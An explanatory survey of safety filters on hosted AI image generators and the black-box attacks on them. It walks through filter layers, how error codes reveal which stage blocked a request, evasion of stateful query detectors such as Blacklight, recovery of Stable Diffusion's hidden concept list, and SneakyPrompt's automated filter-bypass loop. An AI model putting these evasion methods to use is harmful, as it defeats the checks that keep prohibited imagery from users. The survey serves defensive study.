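# Safety filters for AI image generators and the black-box attacks on them

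## How a hosted image generator is filtered and what an outsider can observe

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many of these programs run on their makers' own servers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, Google's Imagen and Gemini models, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX series. A customer sends text, and sometimes a picture to edit, over the internet and receives a picture in return, but never gets a copy of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, by contrast, and run it without the developer's filters. OpenAI counts more than 4 billion pictures a week across its services, according to Arab 48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026).

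Companies that host image generators forbid some kinds of images and enforce their rules with safety filters, which automatically check what goes into the generator and what comes out. Google Cloud's policy, for example, prohibits sexually explicit content, intimate imagery without consent, hate speech, harassment, the promotion of self-harm or violent extremism, and anything related to the sexual abuse of children. Outsiders keep finding requests that get past the filters, even though they have very little information about them. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send requests and see responses but cannot inspect the model or its filters. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which change to a prompt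 will push the output in a chosen direction. It is still unclear whether anything can stop a black-box attack that needs only a handful of requests. Stating that question precisely requires knowing what the filters check and what an outsider can learn from them.

### From prompt to picture

Most of the early research on attacks and defences used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model whose workings Zhang and colleagues set out in detail. The program first turns words into numbers. A text encoder (in Stable Diffusion a network with the name CLIP) converts the prompt into a list of numbers, c, that represents its content. The picture begins as random noise in a compressed form. At each of many steps a second network estimates how much of the current image is noise, and the program removes some of it. To make the result follow the prompt, the program estimates the noise twice, once with the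 prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two:

ε̃ = ε(empty) + α · (ε(c) − ε(empty)), with α greater than 1

Here ε is the estimated noise, and α sets how strongly the text influences the image. After the last step, a decoder expands the compressed image into pixels.

This procedure is called diffusion, but newer systems often work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the company's earlier DALL·E series as diffusion models and GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive. An autoregressive generator builds the picture in sequence, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces already in place, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word.

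Both methods involve chance, so the same prompt gives a somewhat different picture each time. Both also work from an encoded version of the text, so two prompts with almost no words in common can produce similar pictures. A filter that checks the prompt is usually a separate program with its own way of representing language. It may therefore approve a prompt that the generator turns into a prohibited image, and much of the attack literature is about exploiting this mismatch.

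### The path of one request

A prompt filter first checks the user's text, and any uploaded image, before the generator starts work. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes the common designs: keyword blocklists, text classifiers trained on labelled examples, and language models that assess the request as a whole. The filter may reject the prompt or rewrite it into something milder. Companies favour it as a first barrier because it uses little compute, and rejected prompts never reach the generator, which uses more.

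Next comes the generator, which may have model-side safeguards. These are changes made to the generator through its training data or later training to stop it from drawing prohibited content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions safety classifiers that reduce harmful and explicit material in the training data. Researchers have also retrained finished models to erase particular concepts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes another kind of safeguard in a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a prohibited request into a safe picture.

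The output filter is the last check, and it examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Because it examines the picture, clever wording alone does not defeat it, though some systems also compare the picture with the prompt at this stage. The filter can still miss violations. Arab 48 reported that when OpenAI added short animations in November 2026, the company conceded that a violation can arise from the movement or order of frames even when no single frame is objectionable, and that such cases remain hard to detect. Current commercial services combine several of these layers.

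### What comes back to the sender

An outsider sees only the system's response, which may be a written refusal, an error, a milder picture than the one requested, or the picture the user wanted. How much each response reveals about the filters depends on the interface.

Google's documentation distinguishes a refusal by the model, which arrives as ordinary text, from a block on the prompt and a block on the image, and each has its own status. Numeric codes can also identify the category of harm and, for most categories, the stage at which the filter acted. Black Forest Labs likewise returns different statuses for inputs and outputs that its moderation flagged.

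An attacker benefits from knowing which stage stopped a request. If the prompt is blocked, the attacker learns only that the text failed. The generator never ran, so the later layers remain untested. If the picture is blocked, the text passed and the generator drew something the output filter classified as a violation. Unless that filter was wrong, it was the only barrier left. A picture milder than the one requested is harder to interpret. No filter blocked it, but the attacker cannot tell whether a rewriting step removed the prohibited content, the generator's training suppressed it, or the generator misinterpreted the prompt. If the service delivers a prohibited picture, the search is over, and the same request may work again.

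Some interfaces return more than a yes or no. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes a request for four pictures that returns only two because the filter removed the rest, so the count indicates how close the prompt is to the filter's limit. Callers can also request confidence scores by category, to one decimal place. These scores show whether rewording a prompt moved it closer to the limit or further away, which a refusal alone does not. However, Google returns no scores for pictures that the filter removed, and it withholds the scores of some of its more sensitive filters entirely.

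Providers publish filter details because honest developers need them. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a programmer reports requesting a close-up of a determined man with short brown hair, a sharp suit and a very common name, and receiving no image. The error message indicated that images had been filtered out after generation, but Google's table lists the accompanying code under detection of a celebrity in the prompt. Without the code, the programmer would have looked for the problem in the wrong place. The code gives the same help to an attacker whose request is blocked. OpenAI has closed one such channel. Its interface has a field for the prompt as revised by the system, but according to OpenAI's *Create image*, the current GPT image models omit it, so a caller cannot see what a rewriting step changed.

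Researchers often assume less feedback than these services supply. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026) assumes a strict black-box setting in which the attacker sees only the combined decision of all the filters and never learns which one blocked the request. An attack that works under that assumption should work at least as well against an interface that shows the stage at which a request was blocked.

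A blocked request also costs an attacker almost no money, though it takes some time and carries some risk of detection. Google does not charge for images that its filter blocks, and Black Forest Labs' *Why did my request fail?* confirms that the company charges for neither flagged inputs nor flagged outputs. This policy is fair to customers whose harmless requests fail.

The provider of a hosted image generator can also observe its attackers. OpenAI, for example, lets developers attach a stable identifier for each end user to their requests, for safety monitoring and abuse detection. How exposed an attacker is depends partly on the method of attack. Some attackers send a request, study the response, adjust and try again. Each request sent to the image generator under attack counts as a query, whether or not it returns a picture. Stateful detection, which spots an attack from the pattern of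 a user's requests over time, relies on patterns such as a long run of near-identical failures.

Other attackers develop the request against a surrogate model, which they run privately as a stand-in for the target, and send it to the target only when it is ready. *Mind the Gap* calls its attack "zero-query" in its title because the preparation uses none of the target's responses, though obtaining a picture still takes at least one query. Preparing a request this way avoids a trail of failed attempts on the target. However, the surrogate's filters and generator differ from the target's, so a request that works on the surrogate may fail on the target.

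### The attacker's constraint and the defender's two errors

Whichever way the attacker prepares, the same constraint applies. Let x be the request and y the picture that the generator makes from it. A success requires that

- the prompt filter passes x,
- the output filter passes y, and
- the judge counts y as a violation.

In a test, the judge is the person or program that decides whether a picture breaks the rules. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* describes the aim similarly, as evading every filter while keeping the picture faithful to the harmful intent. These conditions conflict, because a vaguer request passes the filters more easily but tends to lose the harmful content.

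The last two conditions concern the same picture, so an attack succeeds only when the output filter passes a picture that the judge counts as a violation. If the filter and the judge always gave the same verdict, no prompt could succeed. Attackers therefore depend on errors in the output filter, and prompt filters and model-side safeguards reduce the opportunities for such errors. A careless judge can also produce false successes by counting harmless pictures as violations when the output filter was right to pass them.

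The defender has to watch both the share of violations that the filters miss and the share of legitimate requests that they block, known as over-refusal. For a given filter, a stricter threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. Several companies let customers partly control how strict the filtering is. Black Forest Labs accepts a tolerance from 0 (strictest) to 6, with 2 as the default, and OpenAI's interface offers a standard moderation level and a less restrictive one. A test result for such a service means little unless the setting is reported.

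Over-refusal on ordinary requests can be very low. *AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write prompts, sent 7,200 prompts to image generators and received 5 refusals (0.07%), all from the model Flux-Pro. The tasks were harmless by design and a separate safety check screened the prompts before generation, so the figure doesn't measure refusals of borderline requests, such as medical illustration, war reporting or artistic nudes. At the same rate, 4 billion requests a week would produce nearly 3 million refusals.

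### Repeated attempts

A low miss rate per attempt can still leave a determined person with good odds. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, the chance that n attempts in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing an unsafe picture (p = 1%), the chance of getting at least one is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63.4% after a hundred, and 95.1% after three hundred. That 1% is close to the rate in OpenAI's published test of Images 2.5, where between 1.09% and 1.41% of prompts written to elicit violations led to an unsafe picture being shown, depending on the version of the model. OpenAI points out that such prompts are not typical of its traffic, so the test doesn't represent the average user, but it is relevant to someone who sends only prompts of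 this kind.

The formula assumes, not quite accurately, that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next. The generator can produce a different image each time it receives the same prompt, but a prompt filter that runs the same check on the same text will tend to return the same answer, so sending a blocked prompt a hundred times may be no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

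The chance of success also varies with the attacker's goal. In OpenAI's test of the Sunburst version, 0.35% of prompts for political content ended in an unsafe picture, compared with 2.86% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Because of this variation, applying the formula to an average overstates the attacker's success. Suppose half of all goals are impossible and attempts at the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but after a hundred attempts at each goal, the attacker has achieved only 43% of the goals, and further attempts can't raise that share above half.

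The formula underestimates the chances of an attacker who learns from each response, since p then rises with further attempts. A company can also end the series early by closing the account. OpenAI mentions suspensions for continuing patterns of misuse in its biological-risk programme. The formula works best as a baseline for someone who varies the request, learns nothing and goes unnoticed.

### Success per image, per prompt and per goal

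The value of p also depends on what counts as an attempt. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a prohibited picture, but some researchers count each picture as an attempt, while others count each prompt or goal. In an invented test with ten prohibited goals, ten prompts per goal and four pictures per prompt, 8 of the 400 pictures are prohibited ones that get through. They come from six prompts, which serve three goals. The success rate for the same system is therefore 2% per picture, 6% per prompt and 30% per goal. The rate per goal is highest because a goal counts as achieved if any of its forty pictures violates the rules, so this rate already includes the effect of repeated attempts that the formula describes.

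A single request to OpenAI can ask for up to ten images. If each image had an independent 1% chance of being a violation that the filters missed, a ten-image request would have a 9.6% chance of returning at least one such image.

Reports also differ in whether they give a filter's misses as a share of all pictures or only of those that break the rules. For the standard mode of Images 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts meant to provoke violations, and an automated grader judged 685 of them, or 22.0%, to break the rules before any filtering. The filters missed 27, which is 3.9% of the violating pictures and 0.9% of all pictures. In thinking mode the filters missed 58 of 464 violating pictures, or 12.5%, about three times the rate in standard mode. Those 58 were 0.8% of the 6,944 pictures generated, slightly less than in standard mode, because thinking mode produced violating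 pictures much less often. The 12.5% is the better measure of how well the filters work. The 0.8% is only a rough guide to how often a hostile prompt succeeds, because OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts more than once in this mode. If each of the 58 misses came from a different prompt, 1.9% of the prompts succeeded at least once.

### What "stopped" can mean

In the strictest sense, a defence stops an attack if no request ever succeeds. Under the formula, if p is above zero, the chance of at least one success approaches certainty as attempts accumulate, so p must be exactly zero for every request that anyone could write. Testing cannot establish this, because even 3,000 independent attempts without a success are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 0.1%.

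An operator might settle for making success take more attempts than most people are willing to make. At p = 1%, the first success takes a hundred attempts on average, which is tedious for a casual user but trivial for a script. It helps to count the queries needed to find an approach that works on a given system separately from the queries needed per success once somebody knows that approach. Making an approach hard to find protects very little if one patient person finds it and publishes it, and everybody else then needs only one or two queries per success.

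The operator might also accept that some attempts will succeed, and try to detect them and respond by suspending the account or fixing the weakness. This can considerably reduce the attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and, independently, a 5% chance of getting the account closed, the attacker's chance of succeeding before or at the moment of closure would be about 17%, no matter how many attempts he had planned. This assumes that he cannot open another account and that there is a series of attempts to detect. An attack that works on the first query gives the operator only one request to notice, possibly after the image has already been delivered.

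Attackers can see only a hosted generator's responses, but they need only a few queries for each success. The question is whether the operator can block every attack, make success take more time or money than most attackers will spend, or detect each success soon enough to respond effectively, without turning away too many people with legitimate requests.

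## 2017–2023: attacks that learn from queries, and detectors that watch for them

The idea of catching attackers by the pattern of their requests comes from research on image classifiers. A classifier does roughly the reverse of a generator. It takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "stop sign", sometimes with a score for every possible label. Companies rent out classifiers over the internet too, so an outsider has the same black-box access to them as to generators. Each submitted picture is one query.

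The attacker wants an adversarial example, a picture that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but gets the wrong label. If x₀ is the original picture, f is the classifier and t is a wrong label of the attacker's choice, the attack succeeds when it finds a picture x for which

f(x) = t and ‖x − x₀‖ < ε

Here ‖x − x₀‖ measures how much the pixels have changed, and ε is the largest change allowed. Because this limit forces the attacker to finish close to one picture, he tends to submit many pictures that closely resemble it and each other, a pattern that defenders later exploited.

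### Estimating a boundary from scores or labels

A classifier's decision boundary separates the pictures it gives one label from those it gives another. Someone with the classifier's parameters can calculate the gradient, the direction of change that moves a picture towards the boundary fastest. An outsider has to estimate it from the classifier's responses to queries. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, distinguish score-based attacks, which need the score for every label, from decision-based attacks, which need only the label.

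With scores, the attacker can change one pixel value by a small amount h and see how the result moves:

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

The earliest score-based attack, from 2017, changed individual pixel values and estimated the effect of each change from the returned scores. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, so a complete estimate would take 3,073 queries, one for the original picture and one for each changed value. Later methods needed fewer queries because they changed many pixels at once. An attack called NES, for example, adds several random noise patterns to the whole picture and combines the resulting scores to estimate the best direction in which to change it.

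A label alone gives much less information than a score, because it stays the same until the picture crosses a boundary. The label-only version of NES submits a cluster of slightly different copies and uses the share that gets the wanted label in place of a score. With its default settings, one step takes 200 queries. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that already has the wanted label and moves it towards the original in small steps that keep the label, without estimating gradients. HopSkipJump combines this approach with an estimate of the gradient near the boundary.

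Li and colleagues measured these attacks on undefended classifiers, using very small pictures from CIFAR-10 and larger ones from ImageNet, two standard datasets. Each attempt used one source picture and one randomly chosen wrong label, and counted as a failure if it had not succeeded after 100,000 queries.

| Attack | Feedback | CIFAR-10: average queries (success rate) | ImageNet: average queries (success rate) |
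|---|---|---|---|
| NES, score-based | scores | 12,621 (100%) | 11,201 (99%) |
| NES, label-only | label | 67,126 (89%) | 63,492 (20%) |
| Boundary | label | 6,082 (95%) | 67,356 (74%) |
| HopSkipJump | label | 1,205 (100%) | 12,402 (99%) |
| SurFree | label | 1,396 (100%) | 8,783 (100%) |

Even the most efficient of these attacks needed more than a thousand queries for one picture.

### Detecting the search instead of the picture

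Earlier detectors examined each submitted picture separately for signs of tampering, and researchers had broken most of them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting the search that produces an adversarial example. Their detector keeps a history for each account and handles every new query in four steps:

1. A neural network encodes the picture as a list of 256 numbers.
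2. The detector finds the 50 most similar pictures in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the account.
4. The operator closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which query gave him away. The detector then clears that account's history.

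The encoder's purpose is to recognise a picture after small alterations. Shifting a picture slightly changes almost every pixel value, so a direct comparison of pixels would treat the two versions as quite different. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of pictures. One kind of pair consisted of a picture and an altered copy of it, and the other of two unrelated pictures. The training minimised

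‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the codes of a picture and its altered copy, e₃ and e₄ are the codes of two unrelated pictures, and m is a minimum separation. The first term pulls the codes of matching pictures together, and the second pushes unrelated ones apart until they are at least m from each other. Keeping codes instead of pictures also saves storage and reduces the privacy risk to customers.

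The threshold determines how often the detector flags honest customers' queries. Chen and colleagues set it so that if someone submitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in random order, the detector would flag 0.1% of them, or 50. They concede that a real service might need a lower rate.

The unmodified attacks still succeeded every time, but they required many accounts. Label-only NES averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections per adversarial example, while the Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections. Every detection closes an account, so an attacker would need roughly one account per detection.

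Both attacks averaged about 51 queries per account (total queries divided by detections). The detector can't act sooner because it needs 50 earlier pictures for its comparison, so it caught these attacks at almost every opportunity. An attack that needed 50 queries or fewer would never trigger it.

Chen and colleagues also designed an attack, query blinding, to evade their own defence. The attacker alters each picture before submitting it, so that successive queries look less alike but the classifier's responses remain useful. Simple alterations often made the underlying attack fail. NES succeeded in 55% of attempts with random changes of brightness, 7% with rotation and none with one type of random noise, and the successful runs still triggered more than a hundred detections on average. A neural network trained to produce varied copies worked better, succeeding in 76% of attempts with 13,400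 queries and 97 detections. The same attack triggered only 12 detections against a simpler detector that compared pixels directly, so the defence's trained encoder made a considerable difference.

An attacker could also avoid detection by waiting for old queries to drop out of the history. If the operator kept each query for 100 hours, the attack that triggered 97 detections would take more than a year on one account. If the operator kept only the latest 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out the earlier attack queries by submitting unrelated pictures. At Google's price at the time, $1.50 per thousand queries, the extra queries would raise the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500.

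The detector can't stop an adversarial example prepared on a surrogate model, because the target receives only the finished picture. Chen and colleagues recommend combining it with a classifier trained to resist such pictures. In their test, this training cut the success rate of one surrogate attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but it nearly doubled the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures, from 7.8% to 14.6%. The detector also can't stop an attacker who will accept any mislabelled picture. The original classifier was 92% accurate, so this attacker could submit unrelated pictures and expect an error after about 13.

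### Blacklight: one history for all accounts

Closing accounts deters only attackers who find new ones expensive or troublesome to open. Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10 against the 2019 detector and let the attacker switch to a new account after every detection. The detector flagged between 1.0% and 2.1% of the queries, and the attacks succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts, as often as with no defence. Pooling all accounts into one history would have prevented this but made the detector too slow. Checking a new query against a million stored ones took 12 seconds, while the classifier took 50 milliseconds to label the picture.

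Li and colleagues built Blacklight to search a shared history quickly and to reject individual queries instead of closing accounts. It works as follows:

1. It adds a secret random pattern to the pixel values and rounds the results into broad bands, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It arranges the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for ImageNet). A CIFAR-10 picture yields 3,053 overlapping runs.
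3. It converts each run into a number with a one-way hash function, whose results nobody can feasibly turn back into pixels, and keeps 50 of these numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries from all accounts and rejects the query if more than 25 of the 50 numbers match any one of them.

With a million stored queries, the check took between 4 and 8 milliseconds. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four classification tasks, with 500 or 1,000 attempts for each combination. Blacklight detected every attempt before it could succeed. For seven of the attacks, the first detection came after an average of 2 to 8 queries, and Blacklight recognised at least 96.8% of their queries. The Boundary Attack, which moves more slowly towards its goal, was first detected after 18 to 42 queries. When Blacklight rejected every query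 it recognised, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, even if the attacker kept going after rejections.

Li and colleagues also measured how often Blacklight rejects harmless pictures. The rate was 0.37% for a million ImageNet pictures, averaged 0.37% for Flickr pictures that shared a search keyword, and reached 1.74% for frames from the same videos. They left exact duplicates out of the Flickr and video tests, but a live service would reject these because their fingerprints are identical.

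These low rates depend on a very narrow definition of similarity. A conventional image hash, designed to recognise a picture after considerable editing, wrongly flagged more than 10% of the Flickr pictures and 67% of the video frames.

### The 2023 result and the replies

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reported that adapting common attacks raised their success rate against four stateful defences, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

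Later designers tested their detectors against these attacks. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports detecting six of them within an average of three queries and reducing their success rate to 0%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to its most similar predecessor in a graph, so the detector can examine the pattern of a whole sequence instead of making isolated comparisons. According to its published review, it outperformed earlier detectors against both ordinary and adaptive attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that the adaptive attack still succeeded against its detector, but only by adding so much noise that the result no longer served its purpose.

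A detector that stops the 2023 attacks may not stop the next adaptive attack. Blacklight also withstood most of the countermeasures its designers tried, including one by an attacker who knew several of its settings. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) then reported another label-only attack that evades Blacklight, although Blacklight still detected competing attacks in 95% to 100% of cases.

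*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses detectors that compare new queries with recent ones. It derives upper bounds on how many attack queries a general class of these detectors can detect, which limits how much better engineering can help. A looser definition of similarity catches more attackers but also more honest users who submit similar pictures.

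### What changes when the query is a prompt

Query-history detection depends on three assumptions: an attack takes many queries, those queries closely resemble one another, and the attacker can't cheaply replace a closed account. Blacklight depends only on the first two.

Experiments on classifiers suggest that Blacklight detects fewer attacks as the number of queries falls. Li and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by keeping only evenly spaced queries from recorded attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight still detected every attempt by four of the five attacks and 89% of those by the Boundary Attack. The 2020 preprint of *Blacklight* also reported results for ten queries, where detection rates ranged from 31% for label-only NES to 100% for one attack, with 48% for the Boundary Attack. Some attacks on image generators need only a few queries or even one, and a single query leaves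 nothing to compare it with.

A shared history might still help after someone publishes a working prompt. If hundreds of people then submit it, each account's history contains only one copy, but the shared history contains them all. Popular harmless prompts also spread this way, so repetition alone wouldn't show that a prompt is an attack.

The assumption of close similarity is harder to carry over to image generators. An attacker targeting a classifier has to stay within ε of one picture, and Blacklight relies heavily on this restriction. When Li and colleagues let attackers make changes four times as large as usual, the detection rate for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 40%. An attacker targeting an image generator has no such limit, because very different prompts can produce similar pictures. "A dog asleep on a sofa" and "a terrier napping on the couch" describe much the same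 scene but share only "a" and "on". The 2019 detector also couldn't stop a similar attacker, one who would accept any mislabelled picture.

Li and colleagues extended Blacklight to text. They replaced each word of a film review with numbers that represent it and made fingerprints from runs of those numbers. Blacklight detected every attempt by three attacks on a text classifier, after an average of two queries, and no attempt succeeded. Without Blacklight, the attacks took between 537 and 4,642 queries on average. But all three searched for a small change to an existing review, so most of the text stayed the same from one query to the next. A complete paraphrase would leave far fewer matching runs, and a person who writes prompts doesn't have to keep any of the earlier wording.

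A detector could compare the meanings of prompts instead of their words, much as the 2019 encoder compares the content of pictures instead of their pixels. But ordinary users also submit many prompts with nearly the same meaning. *PromptMagician* (2023), which presents a tool for refining prompts, describes refining them as a process of trial and error. Someone designing a poster may ask for the same lighthouse twenty times, changing the weather, the angle or the style, and a detector that compares meanings would have trouble distinguishing these requests from an attacker's search.

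Even a low false-alarm rate could overwhelm the operator. In the film-review test, Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.49% of harmless texts. Suppose a prompt detector had the same false-alarm rate and caught every attack query, and one request in 10,000 belonged to an attack. About 49 of every 50 flagged requests would be harmless. Rejecting those harmless requests would annoy customers, and closing their accounts would be much worse.

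The operator of an image generator knows which requests the service's own filters blocked, a signal that these classifier detectors lack. A designer usually revises a lighthouse prompt after receiving a picture, whereas an attacker who is still searching often rephrases after a refusal. Counting only similar requests that follow a block should therefore spare most ordinary revisions. It would still catch honest users who rephrase harmless prompts that the filter wrongly blocked.

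Uploaded pictures are closer to the problem Blacklight was designed for. If an attacker repeatedly makes tiny changes to a picture to get it past a prompt filter, Blacklight's fingerprints could in principle reveal the series. But customers who edit photographs often upload the same file again with a new instruction, and Blacklight would reject every repeat, so an operator would at least have to exempt exact copies.

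*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) observes that account-based detectors assume an operator can link queries to identifiable people who cooperate little or not at all. This assumption can fail for generators as well as classifiers. A group that shares its results can divide a search among many accounts, none of which has a suspicious history. How much trouble a suspension causes depends on how hard the operator makes it to return under another name. Conversely, a developer who builds an app on a hosted generator may send all customers' prompts through one account. Unless the developer identifies each customer, thousands of unrelated people look to the operator like one very persistent user.

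A limited search of the research literature found no stateful detector built specifically for image generators. The closest evidence comes from *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025), which presents a multi-turn attack on commercial generators that remember earlier turns of a conversation. The specialised defences tested against it, including a check on the system's memory of the conversation, had limited effect. The memory check is meant to detect prohibited content that builds up over a conversation, whereas stateful detection detects signs of a search, so this result doesn't settle whether a detector modelled on the 2019 design would work. It does show that access to a user's earlier requests is not enough if the detector can't recognise how they fit together.

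## 2022–2023: the first image-generator filters and the first automated search against them

OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2 to selected users in April 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download that August. The main safeguards on both generators checked one request or one picture at a time. The first program to search automatically for a way past them needed far fewer queries than the attacks on classifiers.

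### DALL·E 2: cleaner training data and blocked words

OpenAI began by filtering DALL·E 2's training data. It trained classifiers to detect graphic violence and sexual content, ran them over hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and removed whatever they flagged before training the generator. It set the classifiers to miss as little as possible, reasoning that it could always train a model on more data later but would struggle to remove what the model had already learned. The filtering removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly pictures that broke no rule.

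To test the filters' effect, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content on request. It also drew almost only men when asked for a chief executive, a bias that was weaker in the unfiltered copy. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI compensated by giving more weight in training to the kinds of picture the filters removed too often, which reduced both changes to about 1%.

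DALL·E 2 also had a prompt filter for text and uploads. OpenAI published few details, but Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, later inferred from response times that the filter relied on a blocklist. In its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), OpenAI reported improving the text filters after the first month of use. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also limited how many pictures a user could generate at once and had people review questionable ones.

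When a filter blocked a prompt, the user learned only that the prompt might break the content policy. A writer for the Mozilla Foundation had a prompt containing the word "degradation" blocked and could only guess whether the filter had flagged it for politics, deception, violence or harassment.

### Stable Diffusion: a hidden list of concepts

Stable Diffusion came with an output filter whose code was public but undocumented. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how it operates:

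1. CLIP, the network that also encodes the prompt, converts the finished picture into a long list of numbers, its embedding.
2. The filter compares this embedding with 17 stored ones, which the developers had made from words for prohibited concepts.
3. If the picture is too similar to any of the 17, the program blacks it out.

The comparison works because CLIP learned to give pictures and their captions similar embeddings. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

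cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a service bans pictures of dogs, and its embeddings have only two numbers. The stored embedding for the concept "dog" is (3, 4), which has length 5. The embeddings of the three pictures below also have length 5, so each one's cosine with "dog" is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by 25.

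| Picture | Embedding | Cosine with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Wolf | (0, 5) | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Dog half hidden by a sofa | (5, 0) | 15/25 = 0.60 |

A threshold of 0.9 blocks the puppy and passes the wolf, but misses the hidden dog. To catch it, the operator would have to set the threshold below 0.6, which would also block the wolf. No threshold sorts all three correctly, because the wolf's embedding is closer to "dog" than the hidden dog's is.

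Real embeddings are much longer, and cosines between pictures and text are lower. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) measured an average cosine of about 0.30 between prohibited pictures and the prompts that produced them. Stable Diffusion's filter has a separate threshold for each concept. It also stores three "special care" concepts, and if a picture is close to any of these, the filter applies stricter thresholds for the other 17.

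### What the filter covered, and the case against hiding it

The developers had published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by encoding long lists of likely candidates with CLIP and comparing the results with the published embeddings. They found exact matches for 15 and very close matches for the other two. All 17 referred to nudity or sexual content. The filter did not check for violence or gore, and nothing restricted realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited at the time.

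The filter was also unreliable on the subject it was built to cover. Yang and colleagues later tested it with 200 prompts that ChatGPT had written to request prohibited pictures, and it blocked 63% of them before they tried any attack. Some of the rest may have produced harmless pictures or asked for something outside the 17 concepts. The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues requested a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, though none of the pictures was explicit. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the prohibited concepts.

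Rando and colleagues argued from these findings that developers should document their filters openly. A company that built a children's app on Stable Diffusion could easily have assumed that the filter covered violence and not added its own. A hidden list of blocked concepts might also conceal political censorship. Security experts have long held that a system shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Rando and colleagues also recommended other practices from the field, including a public record of known failures and a contact for people who find new ones.

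The developers replied that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues accepted this point but thought hiding the words did more harm than good. After publishing, they also learned that another organisation's public repository already contained a plain version of the list, with no explanation of its use.

The argument for openness about a filter is strong when people can download the generator, because an attacker can study the filter privately or delete it. Secrecy could at least slow down an attacker on a hosted generator, and SneakyPrompt was an early measurement of how much.

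### SneakyPrompt: proposal, query, score, update

Yang and colleagues describe SneakyPrompt, which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, as the first automated framework for getting past the filters of image generators. The attacker has black-box access to the generator and privately runs a public text encoder as a surrogate for part of it. The program starts with a prompt that the filter blocks and repeats four steps:

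1. **Proposal.** It chooses a rewording of the prompt.
2. **Query.** It sends the rewording to the generator.
3. **Score.** A block earns a negative score. If a picture comes back, its score is the cosine similarity between the picture and the original prompt.
4. **Update.** It adjusts its choices so that rewordings like the successful ones become more likely.

The program learns from scores, a method called reinforcement learning. The score combines the attacker's two aims, passing the filter and keeping the meaning, so a rewording that passes because it has lost the prohibited content gets a low score. The search ends when a picture is similar enough to the original request or the program stops without finding one.

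Yang and colleagues tested the program with the 200 ChatGPT prompts, on Stable Diffusion with several filters and on DALL·E 2 with its own.

| Filter | What it checks | Blocked without attack | Average queries | Bypass rate, first use | Bypass rate, re-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | prompt | 100% | 2.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Text classifier | prompt | 94% | 19.7 | 78.8% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's own | picture, against 17 concepts | 63% | 9.5 | 100% | 69.4% |
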